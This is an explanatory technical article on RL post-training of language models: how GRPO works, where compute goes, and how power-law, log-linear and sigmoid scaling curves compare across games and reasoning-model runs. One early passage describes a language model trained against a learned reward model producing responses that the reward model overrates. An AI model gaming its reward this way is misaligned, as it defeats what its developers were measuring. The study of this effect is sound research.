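# Scaling laws for reinforcement-learning post-training, and whether they require exponentially growing compute and data

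## How RL post-training works and where its compute goes

Reinforcement-learning (RL) post-training is a late stage in building a large language model. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text, give it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it to make better attempts more likely. The method works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. It accounts for much of the progress in "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

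A scaling law is a curve, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers have had such curves for years for the earlier stage, pretraining, and developers use them to predict how well a large run will perform. It is less settled whether RL post-training follows similar curves and what they would imply. If each equal gain in performance takes a constant multiple of the compute, or of the training tasks, that the previous gain took, the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of gains, and fewer and fewer companies can afford the next one.

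### From predicting text to scoring attempts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training a model means changing its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities.

Pretraining starts from random parameters and runs over trillions of tokens of text. At each position, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. This raises the average of log π(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), where π is the probability that the model gives to token xₜ after all the tokens before it. Developers can train on this scale because the text doesn't need to be labeled. The resulting model continues text, so it may well continue a question with more questions.

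Supervised fine-tuning repeats the same procedure on a much smaller, curated set of prompts paired with good responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes every training method as pushing the log-probability of some tokens up or down with some weight. The methods differ in where the tokens come from and what the weight is. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, people supply the text and every token gets a weight of 1. In RL, the model writes the text, and the weight depends on how well the attempt went and can be negative.

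In RL from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, scores the language model's attempts during training. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. Its scores are only estimates of human opinion, and a language model trained hard enough against them will produce responses that the reward model overrates. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic that showed this. The researchers split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained language models against only one of the two. The two reward models agreed early on, but at high scores they diverged, and the one used in training overrated the responses.

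A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether the code passes its tests. The program can still have loopholes, and it works only for tasks where someone can write a checker. But its scores do not diverge from correctness the way a learned reward model's can, which is why the Chinese company DeepSeek did not use neural reward models in the large-scale reasoning stage of training DeepSeek-R1.

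The order of the stages varies. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning. R1 went through fine-tuning on worked reasoning, then RL with rule-based rewards, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples (many of them the model's own best responses), then a second round of RL that added learned preference rewards. The term "base model", when used for the model before RL begins, can therefore refer to quite different models.

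### One step of GRPO

*RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, by cameronrwolfe, describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the most common algorithm for large-scale RL on reasoning models, at least in published research. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it with a learned reward model; later work combined it with verifiable rewards. One training step runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks, and the current model makes a group of attempts at each. A complete attempt, reasoning included, is a rollout. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
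2. The scorer gives every rollout a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and in the original version divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The program changes the parameters so that every token in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable in its context, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

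If a model makes four attempts at a problem and one is correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25. The correct attempt then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Dividing these by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, gives +1.73 and −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the correct attempt has as much weight as the three wrong ones combined. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) score wrong attempts −1 instead of 0, which doubles both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, so the results after division are the same.

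| Correct attempts out of 4 | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore gets a large weight. When all four attempts get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem in that step, even though the attempts used as much compute as any others.

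Two further terms keep each update small. One caps the credit for moving a token's probability away from its value when the model wrote the attempt. The other, part of the original algorithm, penalises drift from a fixed reference copy of the model, though many later recipes drop this penalty.

GRPO uses the group's mean to estimate the expected reward, whereas an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses a separate value model that is typically about as large as the language model. GRPO saves the memory and compute for that second network but needs several attempts at every task. In *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026), replacing groups of eight attempts with single attempts plus some extra scoring cut total training time for an 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of between 1.21 and 2.30, depending on the kind of task. The comparison held the number of prompts and steps fixed,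 not the accuracy reached.

Researchers usually report the results of RL post-training as pass@1, the share of tasks that the model solves in one attempt, or as pass@k, the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that the model solves one time in four therefore has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of about 68%. A change in training method can affect the two measures by different amounts. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a variant of GRPO, tested on a small model, scored 6.0 points higher than plain GRPO in pass@1 and 2.1 points higher in pass@4.

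### What one step costs

Compute is commonly measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, whether the chip is busy or waiting, so GPU-hours track cost more closely than FLOP do. *Athanor* (2026), a study of AI agents that run post-training experiments, found a median rental price of $3.49 per GPU-hour across 41 cloud providers for the class of chip it used.

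Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter: 2 to run the model forwards and 4 to work backwards through it to find how each parameter should change. We can use these rules of thumb to estimate the compute for one training step with the settings Khatri and colleagues used for mathematics: 48 prompts, 16 attempts at each, up to 12,288 tokens of thinking per attempt, and a model of 8 billion parameters.

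- Rollouts: 48 × 16 = 768
- Tokens: 768 × 12,288 ≈ 9.4 million
- Generating them: 2 × 8 billion × 9.4 million ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
- Training on them: 6 × 8 billion × 9.4 million ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
- Together: about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

This estimate is calculated, not measured. The final answers, at up to 2,048 tokens each, could add another sixth. It is still an upper estimate, because it assumes every attempt runs to the maximum length, and most stop well short of that. In the RL run for the larger model in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the average attempt had about 3,700 tokens against a limit of 16,384. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of language models, the average was 14,628 against a limit of about 32,000. If attempts here filled the same fractions of the limit, the step would take between 1.4 and 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

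### Why generation takes most of the chips

By this count, training uses three quarters of the compute, but generation usually takes more time. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* reports that in one GRPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model, generation took 72.9% of the running time and training updates took 12.7%, even though the run cut attempts off at 1,024 tokens.

During generation, a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it does comparatively little arithmetic with them before fetching them again. Running many attempts in parallel lets each fetch serve more tokens, but the chip's memory limits how many attempts it can run. During training, all the tokens of a finished attempt already exist, so the chip can process thousands of them at once and spend its time calculating.

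Longer reasoning increases the share of time spent on generation. In the short, low-compute opening stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 37% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 23% for a 30-billion-parameter one. In the next stage, with longer reasoning, the shares were 81% and 87%. A few responses that ran to the token limit accounted for most of the clock time in the larger model's run.

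A simple GRPO step cannot finish until its longest attempt does, so stragglers leave chips waiting. In *Athanor*, this waiting left chips almost idle for 155 of the roughly 3,090 GPU-hours that the jobs held. Developers have two main remedies. They can start a new attempt as soon as any old one finishes. Olmo 3's developers estimate that without this they would have wasted up to 54% of their generating compute. They can also overlap generation with training, so that one set of chips keeps generating attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while another set updates the parameters.

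Overlapping generation and training means dividing the chips between them, and the division shows where the compute goes. Khatri and colleagues used 64 chips to generate and 16 to train. By the 2-and-6 rule, the generation chips, four fifths of the total, did about a quarter of the arithmetic. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the developers used 20 servers for generation and 8 for training, and the training servers still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the split was 7 to 2, and they estimate that generation used about 14 times as much compute as training after allowing for idle time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's environmental footprint, finds that generation also dominates the energy use of the RL stage.

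Not every run follows this pattern. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes one that gave each role 32 of its 64 chips. The run trained GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token. The developers spread the model over the training chips to fit their memory limits, and a model that large needs many chips just to hold it during training, which probably explains part of the even split.

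Khatri and colleagues' runs took about 1.5 GPU-hours per step. That is around $5 per step at the rental price in *Athanor*, if their newer chips cost no more, and about seven seconds of chip time per rollout. Tasks that involve long sequences of actions on a computer can take much more. The company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 chips, for a much larger model built for coding and agentic work. If every chip ran throughout, each rollout took roughly four minutes of chip time, about 36 times as much as in Khatri and colleagues' runs.

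Few people outside the large laboratories had reason to do such calculations before OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024. OpenAI's charts showed performance rising smoothly with RL compute, and also rising with the compute spent on each answer. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with comparable performance, downloadable parameters and a technical report on its training. Other developers could now try to get similar gains from RL, and they needed to know how long the gains would continue and how much compute each further improvement would take.

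## Power laws, log-linear laws and sigmoids, and what "exponential" means in each

A developer can fit a curve to past RL runs and use it to estimate how much compute the next improvement will take. The estimate depends on the kind of curve and the unit of improvement. Researchers have mostly fitted three kinds of curve. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the error, or the distance to some limit, by a fixed factor. Under a log-linear law, the same multiplication adds a fixed number of points to the score. A sigmoid law is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The score rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens at a ceiling. People call all three "exponential", but they differ in which gains require a constant multiple of the compute.

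### Power laws in pretraining

Researchers usually grade a pretrained model by its loss, the average of −log π(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) over text that was not in its training data. A lower loss means better predictions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of training text and in compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute C, the formula is L(C) = (C₀/C)^α, where C₀ and α are fitted constants. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), later studies got better fits by adding a constant, giving L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α. Researchers usually interpret L∞ as the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

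Halving the excess loss, L − L∞, requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α is 0.5 but 1,024 if α is 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that α is small in many language-model experiments, so large multiples of compute can bring only modest reductions in loss. It also treats power laws as local descriptions of the data, since the slope can change between ranges.

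Compute therefore grows exponentially with the number of halvings. But each halving removes less loss than the one before. The first might take the excess from 1 to 0.5, and the next from 0.5 to 0.25. For equal reductions in loss, compute grows faster than exponentially, because each reduction multiplies it by more than the last. With α at 0.1, going from an excess of 1.0 to 0.9 takes about 2.9 times the compute, and going from 0.2 to 0.1 takes 1,024 times the compute.

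Any such law also assumes a particular way of allocating the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, they trained over 400 models and, in one of three approaches, fitted the loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. (These A and B are unrelated to the A and B of the sigmoid below.) They concluded that model size and text should grow at the same rate. For the compute used to train Gopher, an earlier model, this meant a model a quarter of the size with four times the text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher with the same training compute.

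### Log-linear laws

A log-linear law has the form S(C) = a + b·log₁₀C, where S is the score, C is compute, and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Solving for compute gives C = 10^((S − a)/b), so the compute needed is an exponential function of the score in the strict mathematical sense. If b is 10 percentage points, going from 40% to 50% takes ten times the compute, and going from 40% to 90% takes 100,000 times the compute.

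This is compatible with steady progress. As long as a developer's budget grows by a constant factor every year, the score rises by the same number of points every year. But the law can't hold forever for a score with a maximum, because the line would eventually pass 100%.

### Sigmoids

Khatri and colleagues describe their RL runs with a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling, the score that the training recipe would reach with unlimited compute on the same model and data. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the available gain, A − R₀. B, the efficiency exponent, determines how steeply the score rises towards the ceiling.

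The formula is easier to read in terms of f, the share of the available gain that the model has made so far. With f = (R − R₀)/(A − R₀), it becomes

f / (1 − f) = (C/Cmid)^B

The left side is the ratio of the gain already made to the gain still left. That ratio follows a power law in compute, so doubling it always takes 2^(1/B) times as much compute.

Close to the ceiling, f is almost 1, so the remaining share, 1 − f, is approximately (Cmid/C)^B. The remaining gap, A − R, is then about (A − R₀)·(Cmid/C)^B, which shrinks as a power law in compute. With B = 1, each doubling of compute halves the gap. Khatri and colleagues derive the same result and note that it is the formula people use for pretraining, with a ceiling on the score instead of a floor on the loss.

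Near its midpoint, the sigmoid is close to a log-linear law. The slope of f against the natural logarithm of compute is B·f·(1 − f), which equals B/4 at the midpoint and changes slowly on either side. If B is small, a tenfold increase in compute near the midpoint therefore adds roughly 0.58·B of the available gain. Between the 20% and 80% points, a straight line joining them stays within 1.7% of the available gain from the sigmoid.

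The curve is S-shaped when GPU-hours are plotted on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, if B is 1 or less, each additional GPU-hour adds less than the one before it from the start, so the curve has no S shape.

In Khatri and colleagues' longest RL run, a power law, the form used for pretraining, predicted the ceiling less reliably than a sigmoid. A power law fitted to the range from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at a 100% pass rate, and one fitted from 5,000 to 50,000 put it at 74%. Sigmoids fitted to the same two ranges both gave 64.5%, close to where the run levelled off. The power law recovered the right ceiling only when fitted to data from late in the run, when the developer has spent most of the money.

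### The same S can be cheap or ruinous

To find how much compute must grow to move from one share f of the gain to another, we divide the second value of f/(1 − f) by the first and raise the result to the power 1/B. The value is 1/9 at 10% of the gain and 9 at 90%, so compute must grow by a factor of 81^(1/B). From 20% to 80%, the value goes from 1/4 to 4, and the factor is 16^(1/B).

| B | From 20% to 80% of the gain | From 10% to 90% | From 90% to 99% |
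|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times the compute | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 16 times | 81 times | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 256 times | 6,561 times | 121 times |
| 0.3 | about 10,000 times | about 2.3 million times | about 3,000 times |

Suppose a model reaches 20% of the available gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. At the $3.49 per GPU-hour reported in *Athanor*, that is about $3,500. With B at 2, getting to 80% takes 4,000 GPU-hours in total, or $14,000. With B at 0.3, it takes about 10 million GPU-hours, or some $36 million. The two curves look the same on a chart if the person drawing it stretches the compute axis to fit, so the shape alone reveals nothing about the cost. One needs the numbers on the axis. (For their main recipe, Khatri and colleagues fitted a B of nearly 2.)

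The table also assumes that the target is below the ceiling. If A is 60%, no amount of compute gets the model to 65%, whatever B is, so it is misleading to say that this gain needs exponentially more compute. To reach 65%, the developer has to change something that the fit holds fixed, such as the recipe, the base model or the training tasks.

### A straight line or the middle of an S

It is hard to tell a log-linear law from a sigmoid using only the steep part of the curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to two training runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One run used mathematics problems, and the other used the same problems plus some coding. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

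The straight line and the sigmoid both fitted the first 200 steps well, with an average R² above 0.99, and were often nearly indistinguishable. They diverged only when the runs continued past that point. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, but the mixed run flattened. On several benchmarks and on the average score, the sigmoid matched the mixed run better, while the straight line predicted scores that were too high.

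Cheng and colleagues also derive both laws from a simplified theory of RL, in which training shifts probability towards strategies that work. If the probability of picking a working strategy rises from a to b over the fitted range, the error of either law is at most of the order of (b − a)². They calculate bounds below 1% for ranges of up to 30%. The theory covers a single training problem and assumes that the model's skill at carrying out a strategy has stopped changing. It explains why either law can fit a short range, but doesn't guarantee that the fit will hold over a longer one.

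The choice of curve matters when extrapolating. A straight line through the 20% and 80% points of a sigmoid reaches the ceiling at an amount of compute where the sigmoid has made only 91% of the gain. A developer who trusted the line would expect the full gain by that point, and would expect performance to keep rising past the ceiling at the same rate.

### Equal gains in which unit?

Even with the right curve, the size of a gain depends on how it is measured. If one model improves from 50% to 60% on a test and another improves from 89% to 99%, both gain 10 percentage points, but the first makes 20% fewer errors and the second makes about 91% fewer.

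In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a success rate p, the first gain is 0.41 and the second is 2.50. If both models are on a sigmoid that runs from 0% to 100% with B = 1, the first gain takes 1.5 times the compute and the second about 12 times. The second takes much more compute per percentage point, but in both cases each unit of log-odds multiplies compute by about 2.7.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are another logarithmic unit. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should win ten games for every one it loses. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that if Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then playing strength, the quantity whose ratio gives the odds of winning, follows a power law. We can take this a step further. If a tenfold increase in compute adds d Elo points, the chance of beating a fixed opponent is

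1 / (1 + (C*/C)^(d/400))

where C* is the compute at which the two are evenly matched. This is the sigmoid again, running from 0 to 1, with B equal to d/400. The same results are therefore a straight line in Elo, a power law in the odds of winning and an S in the win rate. They do not become more or less exponential when someone redraws the chart, but a reader who sees only one version could easily think so.

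The length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, raises the same issue. Suppose that length is proportional to compute. Compute then grows exponentially with the number of doublings in task length, but each additional hour takes the same amount of extra compute. A customer who would pay ten times as much for a ten-hour task as for a one-hour task would see no diminishing returns. The choice of unit depends on what the gain is for and can't be determined from a fit to the data.

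### Two-player games

Researchers studied RL scaling in games for years before they studied it in reasoning models. Two-player games suit this work because researchers can calculate players' ratings directly from match results.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero agents to play the board game Hex. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, with a neural network guiding a search through possible moves. Among the best agents at each amount of compute, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute would win about two thirds of their games. This corresponds to a B of 1.25 by the conversion above. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of beating a fixed opponent would take about 34 times the compute.

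Jones also varied the size of the board. Each step up in size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7, so a board six sizes larger would take 7⁶, or roughly 118,000 times as much. The compute needed grows exponentially with both the rating and the board size. The slope of Elo against log compute stayed the same across board sizes, which let Jones predict results on large boards from low-compute experiments on small ones. Individual training runs followed a rough S-curve and flattened out, and the straight line in Elo must also end at perfect play.

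Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities with AlphaZero in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Elo depends on the pool of players, so the trend could have been an artefact of rating the agents against one another. They therefore recalculated the ratings using only games involving solver programs of varying strength. Elo still rose with the logarithm of model size, at almost the same rate.

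### Games without an opponent

Most RL tasks have no opponent, and researchers usually report the average return, the total reward that an agent collects in one attempt. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) explains why this may not rise smoothly. In Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent has to learn to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but needs little further skill to average 15 or 20. The learning curve rises in uneven steps because of how the designers awarded points.

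"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" measures performance in compute. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the least training compute a model of any size in the same family needs to reach the same average return. If averaging 15 points in Starpilot takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP, any agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP.

In these units, Hilton and colleagues found power laws in model size and in the amount of play, across three Procgen video games (Starpilot, CoinRun and FruitBot), a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. Researchers can use these laws to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more play, but not to tell whether returns diminish, because the units are defined so that the best agents lie on a straight line. They also can't use the laws to predict scores that no agent has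 reached yet, unless the game has some ordinary measure that changes smoothly with compute.

In CoinRun, an attempt either succeeds or fails, as with a mathematics problem that has a verifiable reward. The ratio of failures to successes was inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.40 in easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode. This is also the sigmoid, with a ceiling of 100% and B equal to those exponents. Improving from 90% to 99% success therefore takes about 400 times the compute in easy mode and about 150 times in hard mode. The fit excludes early training, when agents succeeded in fewer than two out of three attempts, so it describes only the upper part of the S-curve.

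For Dota 2, the smooth measure was TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. The power law fitted except at the highest ratings, where the authors suspect this family of models was approaching a maximum.

The same experiments help separate how steep a curve is from where it starts. In the digit task, Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon, roughly the number of past actions that share the credit for each reward. The training needed to reach a 1% error rate grew approximately linearly with the horizon. In theory, a longer horizon should therefore multiply the training needed for every performance level without changing the exponent. Something similar may explain why a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the shortest-horizon digit task, even though the two tasks had very similar exponents.

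In the sigmoid, a hard task can have a large Cmid and an ordinary B. It then takes a lot of compute to make substantial progress, but each further gain requires no larger a multiple of compute than on an easy task. However, the digit experiment leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard, since each digit is independent of the last and the agent never has to discover a rare sequence of actions that works. The authors also warn against relying on the exact exponents, partly because they took measurements at different points of one run instead of tuning a separate run for every budget.

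### Predictions tested at 10 and 100 times the compute

These studies fitted curves to existing results. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) focused more on prediction in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind paper. They used A2C, a fairly simple algorithm, to train agents from scratch in Starpilot and in Craftax, an open-ended game with enemies, dungeons and many separate achievements.

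Elo ratings for single-player games came from comparing agents on 1,024 instances of each game set aside for evaluation. The agent with the higher return on an instance won, and a tie gave each agent half a win. A standard statistical model turned these results into ratings, with a randomly acting agent at zero.

They first searched for good training settings at small compute budgets. Rules fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁶ FLOP gave settings for 10¹⁷ FLOP that did almost as well as the best found by exhaustive search, with an average return of 32.0 against 32.3 in Starpilot and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax. They then trained models of several sizes at each budget, ten times each, to find the best size and its rating. The best size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, a little below the 0.5 expected if model and data grew at the same rate.

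The ratings followed a log-linear law. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent would beat one trained with a tenth of its compute on about four in five levels. Zheng and colleagues fitted the law to budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and compared its predictions with results at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Elo at 10 times the compute, predicted | 1,152 | 2,043 |
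| Elo at 10 times the compute, best found | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Elo at 100 times the compute, predicted | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Elo at 100 times the compute, reached | 1,312 | 2,186 |

At 10 times the compute, the predictions missed by about 40 points, in opposite directions for the two agents. At 100 times, both agents fell about 80 points short of the prediction, so an agent with the predicted rating would have beaten the real one on 61% of levels instead of half. This is a good result for a hundredfold extrapolation and would be accurate enough for many planning decisions.

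Craftax gives some reason for caution, though. Among agents whose model size came from the fitted rule at both budgets, the last tenfold increase in budget added about 210 points in Starpilot but only about 123 in Craftax, just over half the expected 224. The settings may have been slightly wrong at the largest scale, or the curve may have begun to bend. We can't tell which from one run at that budget, even repeated ten times.

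The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, up from the previous best published result of 20.6%, but it played for 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent. Zheng and colleagues say they were optimising for compute rather than the amount of practice, so the record is evidence that planned scaling works but provides little evidence about efficient learning.

Laws fitted to average return were much less reliable. In Starpilot, a log-linear law fitted the smaller runs well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, it did not fit even the smaller runs, and its error at 10 times the compute was very large. The agents and levels were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the unit used to measure performance.

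But Elo gets some of its smoothness by discarding information. An agent that scored one point more than its rival on every level would win every comparison, just as if it had scored a thousand more. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rating is relative to the other agents in the pool and has no direct meaning in terms of the task. A developer can use it to estimate the odds that the next model will beat the current one, but not to judge whether the improvement is worth paying for. To plot cost against usefulness, someone still has to convert the rating into results that matter, and that conversion may not be smooth.

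The slopes are also shallow compared with those in the earlier table. The Elo slopes of 241 in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax correspond to B values of 0.60 and 0.56. At these fitted slopes, raising an agent's chance of beating a fixed rival from 10% to 90% would take about 1,500 times the compute in Starpilot and 2,600 times in Craftax, compared with 34 times in Hex. The shortfall in the largest runs suggests that the true multiples could be higher. All of these agents started from random parameters, so the slopes should not be applied to a language model that has already learned a great deal before RL begins.

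### When there may be no law to find

The Craftax results were also less regular at smaller budgets than the smooth trend suggests. The larger of two models did better at 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP, but the smaller one did better at 3 × 10¹⁴. If the best model size rose steadily with compute, the larger model should have stayed ahead at 3 × 10¹⁴.

Zheng and colleagues trace it to the rules of the game. On most levels an agent has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the way to the next level, but on the first level the door to the dungeon is already open. Fighting is easier to learn than finding that door, so agents learn to fight first. Once they learn to enter the dungeon, they stop fighting, because going down brings more reward. Since they replace one skill with another, they don't need a larger network to hold both. A smaller network also gets more practice for the same compute. The agents'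 achievement records fit this account. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOP, they progressed mainly by fighting better, and at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP they entered the dungeon and avoided battles.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described something similar in theory. An RL agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from next, so when it gets better at one skill, it collects more experience of that skill and the signal for everything else weakens. Learning then passes through a series of plateaus, with the agent acquiring one skill at a time even where learning them together would be faster. In pretraining, by contrast, the text stays the same whatever the model has learned.

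Zheng and colleagues conclude that there need not be scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. One irregularity in one game, with one algorithm, is weak evidence for such a general claim. The irregularity was in the best model size, and it lay mostly below the range in which they fitted the Elo law, which worked well from 10¹⁵ FLOP upwards. Their explanation is also partly conjecture, and they expect that another algorithm might behave differently. Still, the mechanism gives a reason why a smooth curve in one environment does not guarantee one in the next, and it could matter for language models trained on several kinds of task at once. If progress on coding changes what a model learns from mathematics problems, its average score may rise smoothly while the separate scores do not. However, a language model starts RL with some ability at most of its tasks, so it may rarely have to acquire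 skills one at a time as the Craftax agents did.

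## Predicting one training run: the ceiling and the speed of approach

The game-playing agents started from random parameters. Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study of whether RL runs on language models follow a predictable curve, fitting their sigmoid to runs with many different training recipes. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1.4 million at the rental price in *Athanor*. They wanted to know which recipes keep improving with more compute, and whether they could predict a model's eventual performance from the early part of a run.

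### Fitting the early part of a run

Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The researchers held out 1,000 problems at random and trained on the rest several times over. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each held-out problem, and its average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

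They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. Those hours cover roughly one pass through the training problems, when the score climbs almost linearly and less stable recipes often stall for a while. To fit the rest of the curve, they paired each ceiling from 45% to 80%, in steps of half a percentage point, with 100 possible midpoints and found the best B for each pair. They kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

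The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the first half closely matched the scores in the second half. The researchers ran similar tests on shorter runs and on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. We can use the fitted curves to calculate how much of the available gain each model had made by the end of the fitted portion.

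| Run | Fit ends at (GPU-hours) | Check ends at (GPU-hours) | Share of gain at end of fit | Share of gain at end of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, longest run | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 8B model, standard run | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |

In the longest run, the second 50,000 GPU-hours added about 5% of the available gain, or at most 3 percentage points, so the result was easier to predict than the doubling of compute suggests. The prediction could still have failed, because several other recipes became unstable when training continued, and a power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling that was far too high. The tests are good evidence that a stable run levels off where the sigmoid predicts once the curve has clearly begun to bend, but much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a large gain from the start of a run.

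### What moved the ceiling

Two changes to the training program raised the fitted ceiling considerably. One was computing the model's output layer in 32-bit precision (FP32) on both the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The two sets of chips run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Small errors matter because the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities.

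The other was the loss, the formula that turns advantages into parameter changes. In DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, a token in a successful attempt drops out of the update once its probability has risen past a cap. CISPO limits the token's weight but keeps it in the update, and GSPO compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. Replacing DAPO's loss with either one raised the ceiling by a large margin, but some GSPO runs collapsed partway through. Under DAPO, the ceiling also depended on where the researchers set the cap.

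Larger batches, longer responses and a larger model raised it too:

| Run | Ceiling (A) | B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8B model, batch size 768, about 14,000 tokens per attempt | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 512 | 60.5% | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Scout instead of the 8B model | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |

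To estimate how much of this could be chance, Khatri and colleagues repeated the standard run three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points in either direction, and they adopted a margin of error of 2 points. The difference between batch sizes of 512 and 768 is therefore negligible, while the 3.5 points from the larger batch or the longer responses are probably real. However, three runs are a small sample for setting a margin, and repeating one recipe doesn't test whether the sigmoid is the right curve.

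Scout passed the 8B model's performance with one sixth of its RL compute. That comparison leaves out the compute for pretraining the larger model.

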